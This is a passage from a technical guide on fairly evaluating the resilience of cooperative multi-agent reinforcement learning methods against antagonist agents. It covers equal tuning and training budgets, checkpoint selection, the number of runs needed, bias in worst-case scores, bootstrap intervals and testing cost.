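The requirement should apply to the average completion rate, not to single episodes. Within an episode, only whole protagonists can finish, so the same threshold is stricter for some team sizes than for others. Suppose each protagonist finishes with a probability of 0.8, whatever the others do, and an episode fails if fewer than 60% of them finish:

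| Protagonists in the team | Number that must finish | Episodes that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 18% |
| 3 | 2 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 36% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

The failure rate falls, rises and falls again as antagonists replace protagonists, even though each remaining protagonist does equally well in every row. The failure rate still allows a fair comparison of methods at a single ratio of antagonists to protagonists, but testers need the average completion rate, which is 0.8 in every row, to see how resilience changes between ratios.

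## Equal training, tuning and model selection

A method can get the best score on every measure because its developers put more work into it than into its competitors. They know their own method best, and may spend weeks adjusting it while running the others with settings from an old code repository. Most of this work is choosing hyperparameters, the settings developers fix before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes a network.

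Trying more settings for one method raises its expected best score, even when it is no better than the other method. Suppose the scores from different settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10, the same for both methods. On average, the best of 5 settings lies 0.12 above the mean and the best of 20 lies 0.19 above it. A developer who tries 20 settings for one method and 5 for the other will therefore find an average lead of 0.07 for the first.

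### How much tuning can change

Li and colleagues measured the effect of 15 hyperparameters in their 18 tasks, changing one at a time from a common set of defaults. In 9 of the tasks, hyperparameters affected performance more than the choice between MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO did ($p < 0.001$). In the most sensitive tasks, changing one hyperparameter altered cooperation by 190%, robustness by 1,123% and recovery by 1,058%.

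These percentages need some care, because they compare each change with what default training had achieved:

$$\Delta = \frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

Here each $R$ is the reward of a team trained with the new settings, trained with the default settings, or not trained. If default training adds 10 points and a new setting adds 5 more, the improvement is 50%. If a disturbance leaves the default team only 1 point above an untrained one, the same 5-point gain is a 500% improvement. The larger figures for robustness and recovery may therefore partly reflect smaller denominators.

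Some settings helped or hurt on average across the tasks:

| Setting | What it does | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate for the critic | The critic learns faster than the policy | Helped |
| Leaky ReLU | Lets a small part of negative signals through the network, where ordinary ReLU blocks them | Helped |
| Early stopping | Keeps the best saved version of the team instead of the last | Helped |
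| More exploration | Makes the agents try more varied actions in training | Helped MAPPO and HAPPO, mixed for MADDPG |
| GAE | Estimates how much better an action was than expected | Hurt |
| PopArt | Rescales the critic's targets during training | Hurt |
| Parameter sharing | Gives all agents the same network | Hurt |

The degrees of freedom in the significance tests suggest that Li and colleagues counted each team's cooperation, robustness and recovery scores as three separate observations. That would overstate the evidence, since the three scores are related. But even if they were fully redundant, the test statistics would shrink only by a factor of about 1.7, and all the effects would remain significant.

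The averages hide large differences between tasks. In additional experiments with MAPPO, switching GAE off cut the return in a simulated running task from about 19,300 to 6,600. Giving each agent its own network raised the return in that task to about 28,300, but lowered it from 18.6 to 11.6 in a StarCraft scenario with three soldiers per side. Using the same settings for every method may therefore be unfair, because those settings may suit one method better than others in the chosen task.

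Settings can also have different effects when combined. Li and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each setting contributed to the best combinations. Leaky ReLU and switching GAE off both received negative weights, although each had helped on its own. The higher critic learning rate kept a positive weight.

#### Gains without a new algorithm

For each task, Li and colleagues then picked the settings with the best combined cooperation, robustness and recovery. They also applied these settings to ERNIE, the method that penalises strong reactions to small changes in observations. The average improvements over the default settings were:

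| Teams | Cooperation | Robustness | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO | 52.60% | 34.78% | 60.34% |
| ERNIE with the same three algorithms | 89.43% | 65.83% | 82.96% |

The figures in the first row are probably somewhat too high, because the same scores were used to choose the settings and to measure the improvement. This bias is smaller in ERNIE's figures, because the settings were chosen using teams trained without ERNIE. ERNIE's figures show how easily a new method could appear to beat it if the developers tuned only their own method. The percentages can't be used to tell whether tuned ERNIE beats tuned MAPPO, because each is relative to a different default score.

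Every method should also be tuned for the same goal. In one example from Li and colleagues, the settings that improved cooperation made the team significantly less robust and slower to recover. If one developer tunes for performance under ideal conditions and another for resilience, the second developer's method may do better on the resilience test for that reason alone.

In the RADAR experiments, Phan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 throughout and gave all agents' networks the same hidden layers. They do not describe a separate hyperparameter search for each method. RADAR therefore did not benefit from extra tuning trials, but the shared settings may still have suited some methods better than others.

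*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) recommends tuning all baselines, the methods used for comparison, with the same compute budget. A tester can do this by fixing the ranges to search and the number of trials for each method. Additional hyperparameters then leave fewer trials for tuning the others. With 12 trials, a developer who has to tune the antagonist ratio in ARTS could test three ratios with only four learning rates each. RADAR adds no hyperparameters, so all 12 trials could go to the learning rate. This is a real advantage of RADAR, and a tester shouldn't remove it by giving ARTS more trials.

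### Equal budgets when one method trains antagonists

Every method in the RADAR experiments trained for 2 million environment steps, but this did not give the protagonists equal practice. Because RADAR's two sides learn in alternate phases, the protagonists learn from 20,000 of the 40,000 episodes. Only about half of them take part in an average episode, which halves the practice for each network again:

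| Measure for a team of $N$ | Method without antagonists | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 2 million | 2 million |
| Sets of agent networks | $N$ | $2N$ |
| Episodes that protagonists learn from | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Average per protagonist network | 40,000 | About 10,000 |
| Agents learning from an average episode | $N$ | About $N/2$ |

The middle column assumes that these methods learn from every episode. For RADAR with four agents, the average per network is 7,500 episodes if the number of antagonists is rounded up and 12,500 if it is rounded down.

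According to Phan and colleagues, the networks update every 1,000 time steps, the combined length of one protagonist phase and one antagonist phase. If this schedule applies to all methods, RADAR's protagonists receive about 2,000 updates, as many as the other methods' agents, but each of their updates uses data from half as many episodes. An individual protagonist is also absent from about half of those episodes.

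Computation is harder to compare. RADAR keeps twice as many agent networks in memory, but the same number of agents act in each episode and fewer of them learn from it. Phan and colleagues expect computation to grow in proportion to team size, as it does for other methods with centralised training, with some overhead for the antagonists, but they report no measured training times.

RADAR's lead in worst-case performance can't come from extra protagonist training, since its protagonists had less of it, but its small deficit with cooperative partners may partly reflect this shorter training. Phan and colleagues tested the teams throughout training, so their data could help to check this. RADAR after 40,000 episodes could be compared with COMA after 10,000, when the protagonist networks have learned from about the same number of episodes. If RADAR still had a deficit, lack of training would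 be an unlikely explanation.

The tester could instead train RADAR for 160,000 episodes, which would give each protagonist network about 40,000 but quadruple the simulation time. Whether that is acceptable depends on which resource is scarce. If the agents train on real machines, every step takes time and wears the machines, so environment steps are the natural budget. With a fast simulator, computing time is more likely to be the limit.

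On-policy methods such as COMA learn only from episodes played with their current policies, while off-policy methods such as QMIX can reuse older episodes. Gorsane and colleagues recommend training on-policy methods for 20 million steps and off-policy methods for 2 million. They argue that the extra steps typically add little time on modern simulators. This rule puts equal training time ahead of equal experience, which would be a poor choice for training on real machines.

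It helps to report each method's environment steps, updates, number of networks and training time, no matter which of these the tester holds equal. If a method leads under one budget but not another, readers can then choose the result that fits their own limits.

### Comparing methods with the same backbone

A backbone is the learning algorithm that a method extends. RADAR's backbone is VDN, to which it adds training with antagonists. It therefore differs from COMA both in how it assigns credit and in training against antagonists, so a lead over COMA cannot show which difference mattered.

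The solution is to compare RADAR with the same backbone without antagonists. The following invented worst-case scores include independent learning as a second backbone:

| Backbone | Without antagonists in training | With antagonists in training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | IAC: 0.20 | RAT: 0.35 |
| VDN | VDN: 0.40 | RADAR: 0.60 |

RADAR leads IAC by 0.40, but only 0.20 of this lead comes from adding antagonists to VDN. The other 0.20 is VDN's lead over IAC without antagonists. Antagonists add 0.15 to independent learning, compared with 0.20 to VDN, so their benefit also depends slightly on the backbone.

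Phan and colleagues trained all four kinds of team, using RADAR with a ratio of 0 as the VDN team. RADAR clearly beat the VDN team in the 16-agent factory, and the comparison between them is the most direct evidence that training with antagonists helped. But the published curves are not enough to fill in the table, because they show worst-case performance for IAC and RADAR but not for RAT or the VDN team. Publishing those two scores would complete the comparison without further training.

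The variant may also be a weaker control than ordinary VDN. With a ratio of 0, there are no antagonists to train in the even-numbered phases. If the protagonists do not learn in those phases either, they learn from 20,000 episodes, compared with 40,000 for a VDN team that learns throughout. Phan and colleagues do not say whether the protagonists learn in those phases, so a tester would have to check their code or train an ordinary VDN team.

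Even if the compared methods share a backbone, any gain in resilience from RADAR could come from training with hostile agents or from practising in smaller groups of protagonists. To separate these effects, a developer could keep RADAR's phases and random ratios but reward the second set of agents for helping the team. If that version were as resilient as RADAR, the antagonists' hostility would not explain the gain.

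Li and colleagues trained ERNIE with each of their three algorithms, which makes a similar comparison possible. A fair comparison would test each algorithm with and without ERNIE, using both default and tuned settings. ERNIE's contribution is then the difference between the two tuned teams' results.

### Choosing which version of a team to test

During training, developers usually save several checkpoints (copies of the team's networks) and then have to choose one to represent the method. Despite its name, Li and colleagues' early stopping is a rule for making this choice. They test cooperation, robustness and recovery at regular intervals and keep the checkpoint with the highest sum of the three.

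Selecting the checkpoint with the highest summed score increased cooperation by 2.85%, robustness by 13.62% and recovery by 2.48% on average compared with the last checkpoint. Part of this gain comes from the selection itself, because the last checkpoint is one of the candidates and the selected one can never have a lower sum in the tests used for selection. A significant difference is therefore almost guaranteed and is weak evidence of how the selected team would do in new tests.

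Luck alone can produce such a gain. Suppose a protagonist finishes its tasks half the time at every checkpoint, and the tester measures this over 50 episodes. The standard deviation of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

The best of 10 checkpoints would then score about 0.61 on average and the best of 100 about 0.68, even though all the checkpoints are equally good. A method with more saved checkpoints has more chances of a lucky score, so all methods should save checkpoints at the same intervals and over the same length of training.

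Running new episodes with the selected checkpoint removes this kind of luck. Gorsane and colleagues recommend testing the best team from training again over 320 episodes, ten times the usual number. But if the new episodes use the same antagonists, the result can still be too high, because the developer chose the checkpoint that copes best with those antagonists.

#### Validation and test antagonists

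Separate antagonists solve this problem. The developer uses validation antagonists to choose the settings and the checkpoint, and the tester uses a second group, the test antagonists, only for the final result. The following completion rates are invented:

| Checkpoint | No antagonists | Validation antagonists | Test antagonists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
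| Last | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The early checkpoint is chosen using the validation antagonists, so the fair result to report is its test score of 0.55. Reporting its validation score of 0.62, or choosing the middle checkpoint for its test score of 0.57, would overstate performance. Selection still helps here, because the early checkpoint scores 0.13 higher than the last one against the test antagonists.

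The RADAR suite has ten sets of antagonists for each ratio. A tester could use three for validation and seven for the final test, or train more sets. Ideally, the validation and test sets come from different algorithms, since a checkpoint chosen for doing well against one algorithm's antagonists will probably also do well against other antagonists from that algorithm.

All methods also need the same rule for selecting a checkpoint, declared before the tests. Taking the last checkpoint is simple but penalises a method that declines late in training, like RADAR's single-protagonist variant. Selecting by ideal performance may miss the most resilient checkpoint, because Li and colleagues found that robustness and recovery can keep changing after cooperation has levelled off. The rule could instead select the checkpoint with the highest average of two scores, its ideal performance and its worst-case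 performance against the validation antagonists.

With that rule, even COMA or QMIX gets some indirect help from antagonists, although neither trains with them. This is fair if every method gets the same help, but the results then describe teams selected for resilience. An operator who plans to use COMA without this selection would learn more from the last checkpoint's scores, so it is useful to report both sets of scores.

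### Tuning and baselines in published work

Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative MARL published between 2016 and 2022. They recorded several practices that help readers judge where an improvement comes from:

| Practice | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same baselines in all environments | 54 | 72% |
| Public code | 36 | 48% |
| Ablation study | 33 | 44% |

An ablation study removes or changes parts of a method to see what each contributes, as Phan and colleagues did with RADAR's variants. Few early papers included such studies. They became more common later, though roughly 40% of the 2021 papers still had none.

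Papers reported very different results for QMIX, the most widely used method in the collection, on the same StarCraft map. Environment version and training time explained some of the variation, but results still differed when these and all other stated details matched. A new method can therefore look better or worse depending on which QMIX result its developers use as the baseline. Gorsane and colleagues also point to earlier work in which a carefully tuned QMIX outperformed newer methods intended to improve on it.

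Developers can also gain an advantage by choosing the tasks. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original StarCraft experiments, in which QMIX did better than VDN across 14 maps. When they kept only six maps, two each of easy, medium and hard, QMIX and VDN performed equally well, and VDN needed less training. Both selections look reasonable, so readers can't tell from the maps alone whether someone chose them after seeing the results.

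The tally of practices doesn't cover how the baselines were tuned. Figures from another field suggest that this can be a serious gap. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) reviewed articles on predicting faults in computer programs and found that none reported the best hyperparameters for their baselines, and 94% also omitted the ranges searched for them. Readers of those articles therefore can't check whether the baselines were tuned well.

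*Open RL Benchmark* (2024) also notes that reinforcement learning researchers often leave important hyperparameters unreported, and that gains from programming details are hard to distinguish from gains due to a new method. In offline MARL, where agents learn from recorded data, *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) provides standardised baselines that a single script can run, along with installation instructions and a file that recreates the software environment. Researchers can then rerun the baselines instead of copying old scores.

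A more recent suite, *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), covers games in which the agents' interests partly conflict. Its reference experiments consist of 25,708 training runs, and it keeps the default seeds and the algorithm and environment specifications in one file. Sharing this file makes unequal settings easy to spot but doesn't ensure equally good tuning. Li and colleagues also started from shared defaults, and tuning still brought large gains.

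All 25,708 runs finished without a crash, but a run can finish even if its calculations have failed, so the suite also records the share of each training curve that consists of valid numbers. Comparisons between methods need a common rule for runs with invalid numbers. If developers repeat or omit those runs for one method without reporting it, that method will seem more reliable than it is.

*Rollout Cards* (2026) documents problems in agent research more generally, including the rules for failed runs. An audit of 50 popular code repositories found 37 discrepancies in how they turned results into scores. Applying different rules to the same stored results could change how the models ranked. The paper therefore proposes publishing the record of each episode together with the scoring rules and a list of everything left out. Researchers could still choose a convenient measure, but others could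 recalculate the scores with a different one.

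## Number of runs, uncertainty and cost

Even with equal tuning and the same test agents, a comparison can rank the wrong method first by chance. If one method leads another by 0.05 in completion rate, testers need to know whether the lead would remain if they repeated the whole experiment with newly trained teams and antagonists.

### Four sources of variation

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a learning algorithm to a subspecies of rat and each trained agent to a single animal. Sending one rat through a maze a thousand times describes that rat precisely but provides little information about the subspecies. Agents trained with the same algorithm also differ, partly because their networks start from random values and partly because each agent's actions change the data it learns from. Patterson and colleagues trained thirty agents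 with the same algorithm in a simple maze, and the agents performed very differently from one another.

A resilience test has four sources of variation: the training runs of the method, the training runs of the test agents, the random placements, and chance events within each episode. If the tester draws a new placement for every episode, the last two can be treated as one. With $R$ teams from separate runs, $A$ sets of test agents and $E$ episodes for each combination, the variance of the average score is

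$$\text{Var}(\bar{g}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{A} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{pair}}^2}{RA} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{RAE}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ describes how much teams from different runs vary, and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ describes how much the sets of test agents vary in strength. $\sigma_{\text{pair}}$ covers cases where one set is unusually harmful to one team, and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ covers variation across placements and episodes. The number of episodes $E$ appears only in the last term, so extra episodes cannot reduce the other three.

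Suppose these standard deviations are 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The standard error, which is the typical error of the average, is then:

| Teams | Sets of test agents | Episodes per combination | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 200 | 10,000 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.034 |
| 20 | 50 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.027 |

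The second row matches a single failure set in the RADAR experiments. Running ten times as many episodes barely changes the error. Training five times as many teams reduces it a little, but most of the remaining error comes from having only ten sets of antagonists.

Those ten sets of antagonists are a sample. Another ten training runs of the same algorithm would produce stronger or weaker antagonists, which would shift every method's score. A tester can ignore this variation when claiming only that one method beats another on this particular suite, but has to account for it when making a claim about antagonists from that algorithm in general. No calculation on the ten sets can justify extending the claim to antagonists from other algorithms.

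### How many runs three experiments used

The experiments behind ARTS, RADAR and the study by Li and colleagues used 50, 20 and 5 training runs, respectively. The table also includes the default that Gorsane and colleagues recommend. The last column gives the true difference between two methods that a standard test would detect in four out of five experiments, assuming that teams vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 and ignoring all other variation:

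| Experiment | Training runs per setting | Difference detected |
|---|---|---|
| ARTS | 50 | 0.06 |
| RADAR | 20 | 0.09 |
| Default of Gorsane and colleagues | 10 | 0.13 |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | 0.20 |

For ARTS, Phan and colleagues drew both the protagonists and the antagonists from their 50 runs. Each average therefore reflects variation on both sides, although it is based on only 50 pairs. Because both sides change from pair to pair, the tester cannot tell whether a bad score comes from a weak team or strong antagonists. The RADAR design can separate the two because it tests every team against every set of antagonists.

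Five seeds are few for judging whether a setting helps in one task, such as a particular power grid, but Li and colleagues mostly make claims about averages over 18 tasks. For example, their test of a higher critic learning rate uses 162 pairs of results, one for each combination of task, algorithm and type of score. They say that their findings are general trends that may not hold in every case.

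A tester can estimate the necessary number of runs from a pilot. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between teams in the pilot and $d$ the smallest difference that matters, each method needs about

$$R \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs for the same chance of detection. At $\sigma = 0.10$, a difference of 0.10 takes 16 runs and a difference of 0.05 takes 64. The tester should fix the number before the main experiment. Adding runs until the favoured method leads would make chance leads much more common.

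### Why the lowest score is too low

Worst-case performance, the lowest score over the test cases, has a problem that more training runs cannot solve. Suppose a single protagonist faces ten equally hard test cases and finishes its tasks half the time in each. The true worst case is therefore 0.5. Over 50 episodes, each measured rate has a standard error of about 0.07, so some of the ten rates come out above 0.5 and others below. The tester reports the lowest, which is about 0.39 on average. In general,

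$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_c \hat{g}_c\right] \le \min_c \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{g}_c\right]$$

where $\hat{g}_c$ is the measured score on test case $c$. The bias grows with the number of cases and shrinks with the number of episodes:

| Equally hard cases | 50 episodes each | 500 episodes each | 5,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

With several protagonists, the bias is usually smaller because each episode then gives an average over more agents.

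Averaging the minimums of 20 teams does not remove the bias, since all 20 are too low in the same way. In the example with ten cases and 50 episodes, a 95% interval for the average would run from about 0.37 to 0.41, which is narrow but excludes the true value of 0.5.

The bias can also reverse a ranking, because it depends on how a team's scores are spread. Suppose team P has a true rate of 0.50 in all ten cases, while team Q has 0.45 in one case and 0.90 in the other nine. P's true worst case is better. But Q's weak case is so far below its others that its minimum is almost unbiased, and the measured minimum averages 0.39 for P and 0.45 for Q.

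For their environment disturbance, Li and colleagues report the worst of 50 episodes with randomly altered properties, which is a noisy measure. If returns follow a normal distribution, the worst of 50 lies about 2.2 standard deviations below the mean. A team whose returns vary a lot from episode to episode therefore gets a low score even if the altered properties do not affect it. Running several episodes with each alteration and averaging their returns before taking the minimum would reduce this effect.

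Reporting a maximum produces the same bias in reverse. In a study of Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues scored the algorithm DER with a protocol that takes a maximum, the one used for its competitor CURL. This changed DER's score by more than the actual difference between the two algorithms.

#### Remedies

One remedy is to split each case's episodes in half, using 25 to find the worst case and the other 25 to score it. The second half does not influence the choice, so luck in the first half cannot lower the score. For team P, the expected score is exactly 0.5. The tester can then swap the halves and average the two scores to reduce noise.

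Splitting is also biased, because the first half of the episodes may select the wrong case. If one case has a true rate of 0.40 and the other nine have 0.50, the hardest case is selected only about a third of the time with 25 episodes per case. The split score then averages 0.47, while the plain minimum over all 50 episodes averages 0.37, which is closer to the true 0.40. On average, the plain minimum is never too high and the split score is never too low, so reporting both gives a useful range.

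A low quantile is less biased than the minimum. With 40 equally hard cases and 50 episodes each, the fourth-lowest score averages 0.41, compared with 0.35 for the lowest. The most direct way to reduce the bias is to run many more episodes at the end of training, when there is only one version of each team left to test.

### Means, interquartile means and profiles

To measure typical performance, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. A few extreme results can dominate an ordinary mean, while the median can stay the same even if a method scores zero on nearly half the tasks.

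They tested these measures with 100 runs of each of five algorithms on 26 Atari games. They then drew smaller samples from these runs to see what a study with few runs would have reported. For one algorithm, the median from 5 runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 0.03 on average, while the algorithm's lead over a competitor was only 0.08. Reliable medians required about 50 to 100 runs. The interquartile mean gave much narrower intervals with the same data.

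The interquartile mean is a poor measure of resilience, though. Suppose 5 of 20 teams drop to 0 when an antagonist joins and the other 15 score 0.80. The interquartile mean is 0.80 because it discards the five teams that failed, while the ordinary mean is 0.60. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, advise using a measure that includes the lowest results when reliability matters.

A performance profile shows the whole distribution. For every score $\tau$, it plots the share of results above $\tau$:

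$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[y_k > \tau]$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the scores. In the example, the curve starts at 0.75, so the reader sees at once that a quarter of the teams failed completely.

### Intervals over training runs

Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 MARL papers and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Like Agarwal and colleagues, they recommend the bootstrap, which resamples the existing data to estimate how much a result would vary. With 20 teams, the computer draws 20 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their results. It repeats this thousands of times, and the confidence interval spans the middle 95% of these averages.

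Resampling must draw whole teams rather than individual episodes. With 20 teams and 500 episodes per team, treating all 10,000 episodes as independent would give an interval of about ±0.01. If the standard deviation between teams is 0.10, the correct interval is nearly ±0.05.

Phan and colleagues show 95% intervals around the RADAR curves but do not say how they calculated them. If they used only the 20 training runs, the intervals reflect the uncertainty from training new teams, with the test agents kept the same.

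### Comparing two methods on the same test cases

Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference between two methods' scores, because checking whether the methods' separate intervals overlap is too strict a test. For example, if one method scores 0.50 ± 0.05 and another 0.58 ± 0.05, their intervals overlap, but the difference is 0.08 ± 0.07, which excludes zero.

A shared test suite makes this interval narrower. If a set of antagonists is unusually strong, it lowers both methods' scores, and much of the effect cancels out in the difference. In the following invented example, the scores vary widely between test cases but the differences hardly vary:

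| Test case | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With the standard deviations from the first table, 20 teams and ten sets of antagonists, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.033 if both face the same sets, and 0.055 if each faces its own ten sets. This assumes that a strong set is equally strong against both methods. If some antagonists harm one method much more than the other, sharing sets reduces the standard error by less.

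Training runs do not form pairs in this way. The seventh run of COMA and the seventh run of RADAR have nothing in common, even if both started from the same seed. A bootstrap for the difference should therefore treat teams and test agents differently:

1. Draw 20 of method A's teams with replacement, and separately 20 of method B's.
2. Draw ten sets of test agents with replacement and use the same ten for both methods.
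3. Calculate each method's average and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

If the claim is only about this particular suite, the tester skips the second step and keeps all ten sets.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the probability of improvement, the chance that a randomly chosen team from one method scores higher than one from the other. With 20 teams per method, the tester compares all 400 possible pairs and counts how many the first method wins. If each method's team scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, a method whose mean score is 0.05 higher wins about 64% of the pairs. An operator who can afford only one training run and uses the better method would still have about a 36% chance of getting a team that scores lower than a randomly chosen team from the other method.

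The RADAR paper reports that RADAR performs slightly worse than COMA, QMIX and IAC with cooperative partners in three environments. Twenty runs might not be enough to distinguish such a small gap from chance, so an uncertainty interval for the difference is most important here. RADAR's larger leads in worst-case performance are less likely to disappear if the experiments are repeated.

### Many comparisons

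The RADAR experiments cover five methods, which form ten pairs, in four environments with two measures, so they allow 80 comparisons. If all the methods were equally good, testing each comparison at a 5% error rate would still produce about four false differences.

The simplest correction is to divide 5% by the number of comparisons and use the result as the significance level for each one. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one false result is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities, so it stays at or below 5%. With 80 comparisons, each is tested at a level of about 0.06%. The intervals become about 1.7 times as wide, and restoring their original width takes about three times as many runs.

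Deciding in advance which comparisons matter takes less computation. Comparing RADAR with each of its four competitors on worst-case performance alone, in four environments, requires only 16 comparisons. The tester should also choose the checkpoint beforehand, because searching a 4,000-point curve for a point where two methods differ adds thousands of hidden comparisons.

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether. A non-significant result does not show that two methods are equal, and with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Confidence intervals avoid this strict division, but testers who report dozens of them still need to correct for multiple comparisons.

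### When even 100 runs are not enough

Jordan and colleagues doubt that most researchers can run enough experiments to rank algorithms reliably. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times in each of 14 simple environments and treated the results as the true values. They then simulated 1,000 smaller experiments at each of several sample sizes and checked how often bootstrap intervals contained those values.

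When all environments counted equally, the intervals were reliable only with more than 100 runs per algorithm and environment, according to the main text (a figure caption gives 50). When the weights came from a game between algorithms and environments, the intervals were reliable with fewer runs, but only because they were very wide. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs. Using more environments reduced the uncertainty. Comparing fewer algorithms also reduced it, unless the leading ones were close together.

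These numbers are much higher than the ten runs Gorsane and colleagues recommend, probably in part because Jordan and colleagues wanted all the intervals to be correct at once. They divided the error rate by the 112 combinations of algorithms and environments, so each end of an interval depended on about two of the most extreme of 10,000 resamples. Small samples give little information about such extremes. They also counted algorithms as tied when their intervals overlapped, which exaggerates the number of ties. A tester who compares two methods on one measure needs fewer runs, particularly if the difference is large.

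They advise making weaker claims about rankings and adding experiments that explain how a method works. In their survey of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 91% compared performance but only 35% included explanatory experiments. In the factory, such an experiment could block one belt and record whether RADAR's protagonists detour more often than those of its variant without antagonists. This may need far fewer runs than ranking five methods, because it compares one behaviour in two versions of a method.

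### The cost of testing

The RADAR paper describes running the suite's 2,000 test episodes after each of 4,000 training phases. That makes 8 million test episodes per training run, not counting tests of the undisturbed team, compared with 40,000 training episodes. Five methods with 20 runs each in four environments would require 3.2 billion test episodes. At 1,000 simulator steps per second, simulating the episodes for one team would take 33 minutes for training and more than four and a half days for testing. The released code would show whether Phan and colleagues really tested this often.

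Testing at fewer checkpoints reduces the cost in proportion:

| Checkpoints tested | Interval in training episodes | Test episodes per run | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | 8,000,000 | 200 times |
| 200 | 200 | 400,000 | 10 times |
| 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 | Equal |
| 1 | Only at the end | 2,000 | One twentieth |

The second row corresponds to the 10,000-time-step interval that Gorsane and colleagues recommend. Twenty checkpoints are probably enough to reveal a slow decline like the one in RADAR's single-protagonist variant. A final test with 500 episodes per case would add 20,000 episodes and greatly reduce the bias of the minimum.

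The tester can use the saved computation for more training runs. With 20 checkpoints, training and testing one team takes 80,000 episodes instead of about 8 million, so the same number of episodes covers 100 times as many teams. Training episodes take more computation than test episodes because the networks also learn, but even if each took five times as much, the same total computation would cover 34 times as many teams. Some of the saved computation should go towards additional test agents, which every method can share.

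The number of settings accounted for most of the computing time in the study by Li and colleagues. They report about 230,000 hours on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, which is equivalent to running one card for 26 years. This averages about 75 hours for each of the 3,060 training runs, including its tests. Using 20 seeds instead of 5 would have taken about 920,000 hours. In the original 230,000 hours, they could have used 20 seeds with eight combinations of algorithm and settings instead of 34. That would have made the results for each task more reliable but covered far fewer hyperparameters.

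### Available software

Testers can build on the code that Phan and colleagues published for their experiments as resilient-marl. Anyone who wants to add a method to that comparison should first check whether the trained test agents are included, since newly trained ones would form a different suite.

Li and colleagues' adv_marl_benchmark suits tests with disturbed observations, actions or environments, and has interfaces for adding other algorithms and environments. Their experiments cover only policy-gradient methods, so a tester would have to add value-based methods such as QMIX.

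Agarwal and colleagues provide the statistical library rliable, which Gorsane and colleagues recommend for MARL. It calculates interquartile means, performance profiles, probabilities of improvement and bootstrap intervals. Its stratified bootstrap draws runs separately for each task, which is correct for Atari because each game has its own training runs. In an antagonist test, however, the same team faces all 40 cases. Entering the cases as separate tasks would treat one team's 40 results as independent, and the interval could be as little as a sixth of the correct width. The tester should therefore calculate one score per team first and enter only the environments as tasks.
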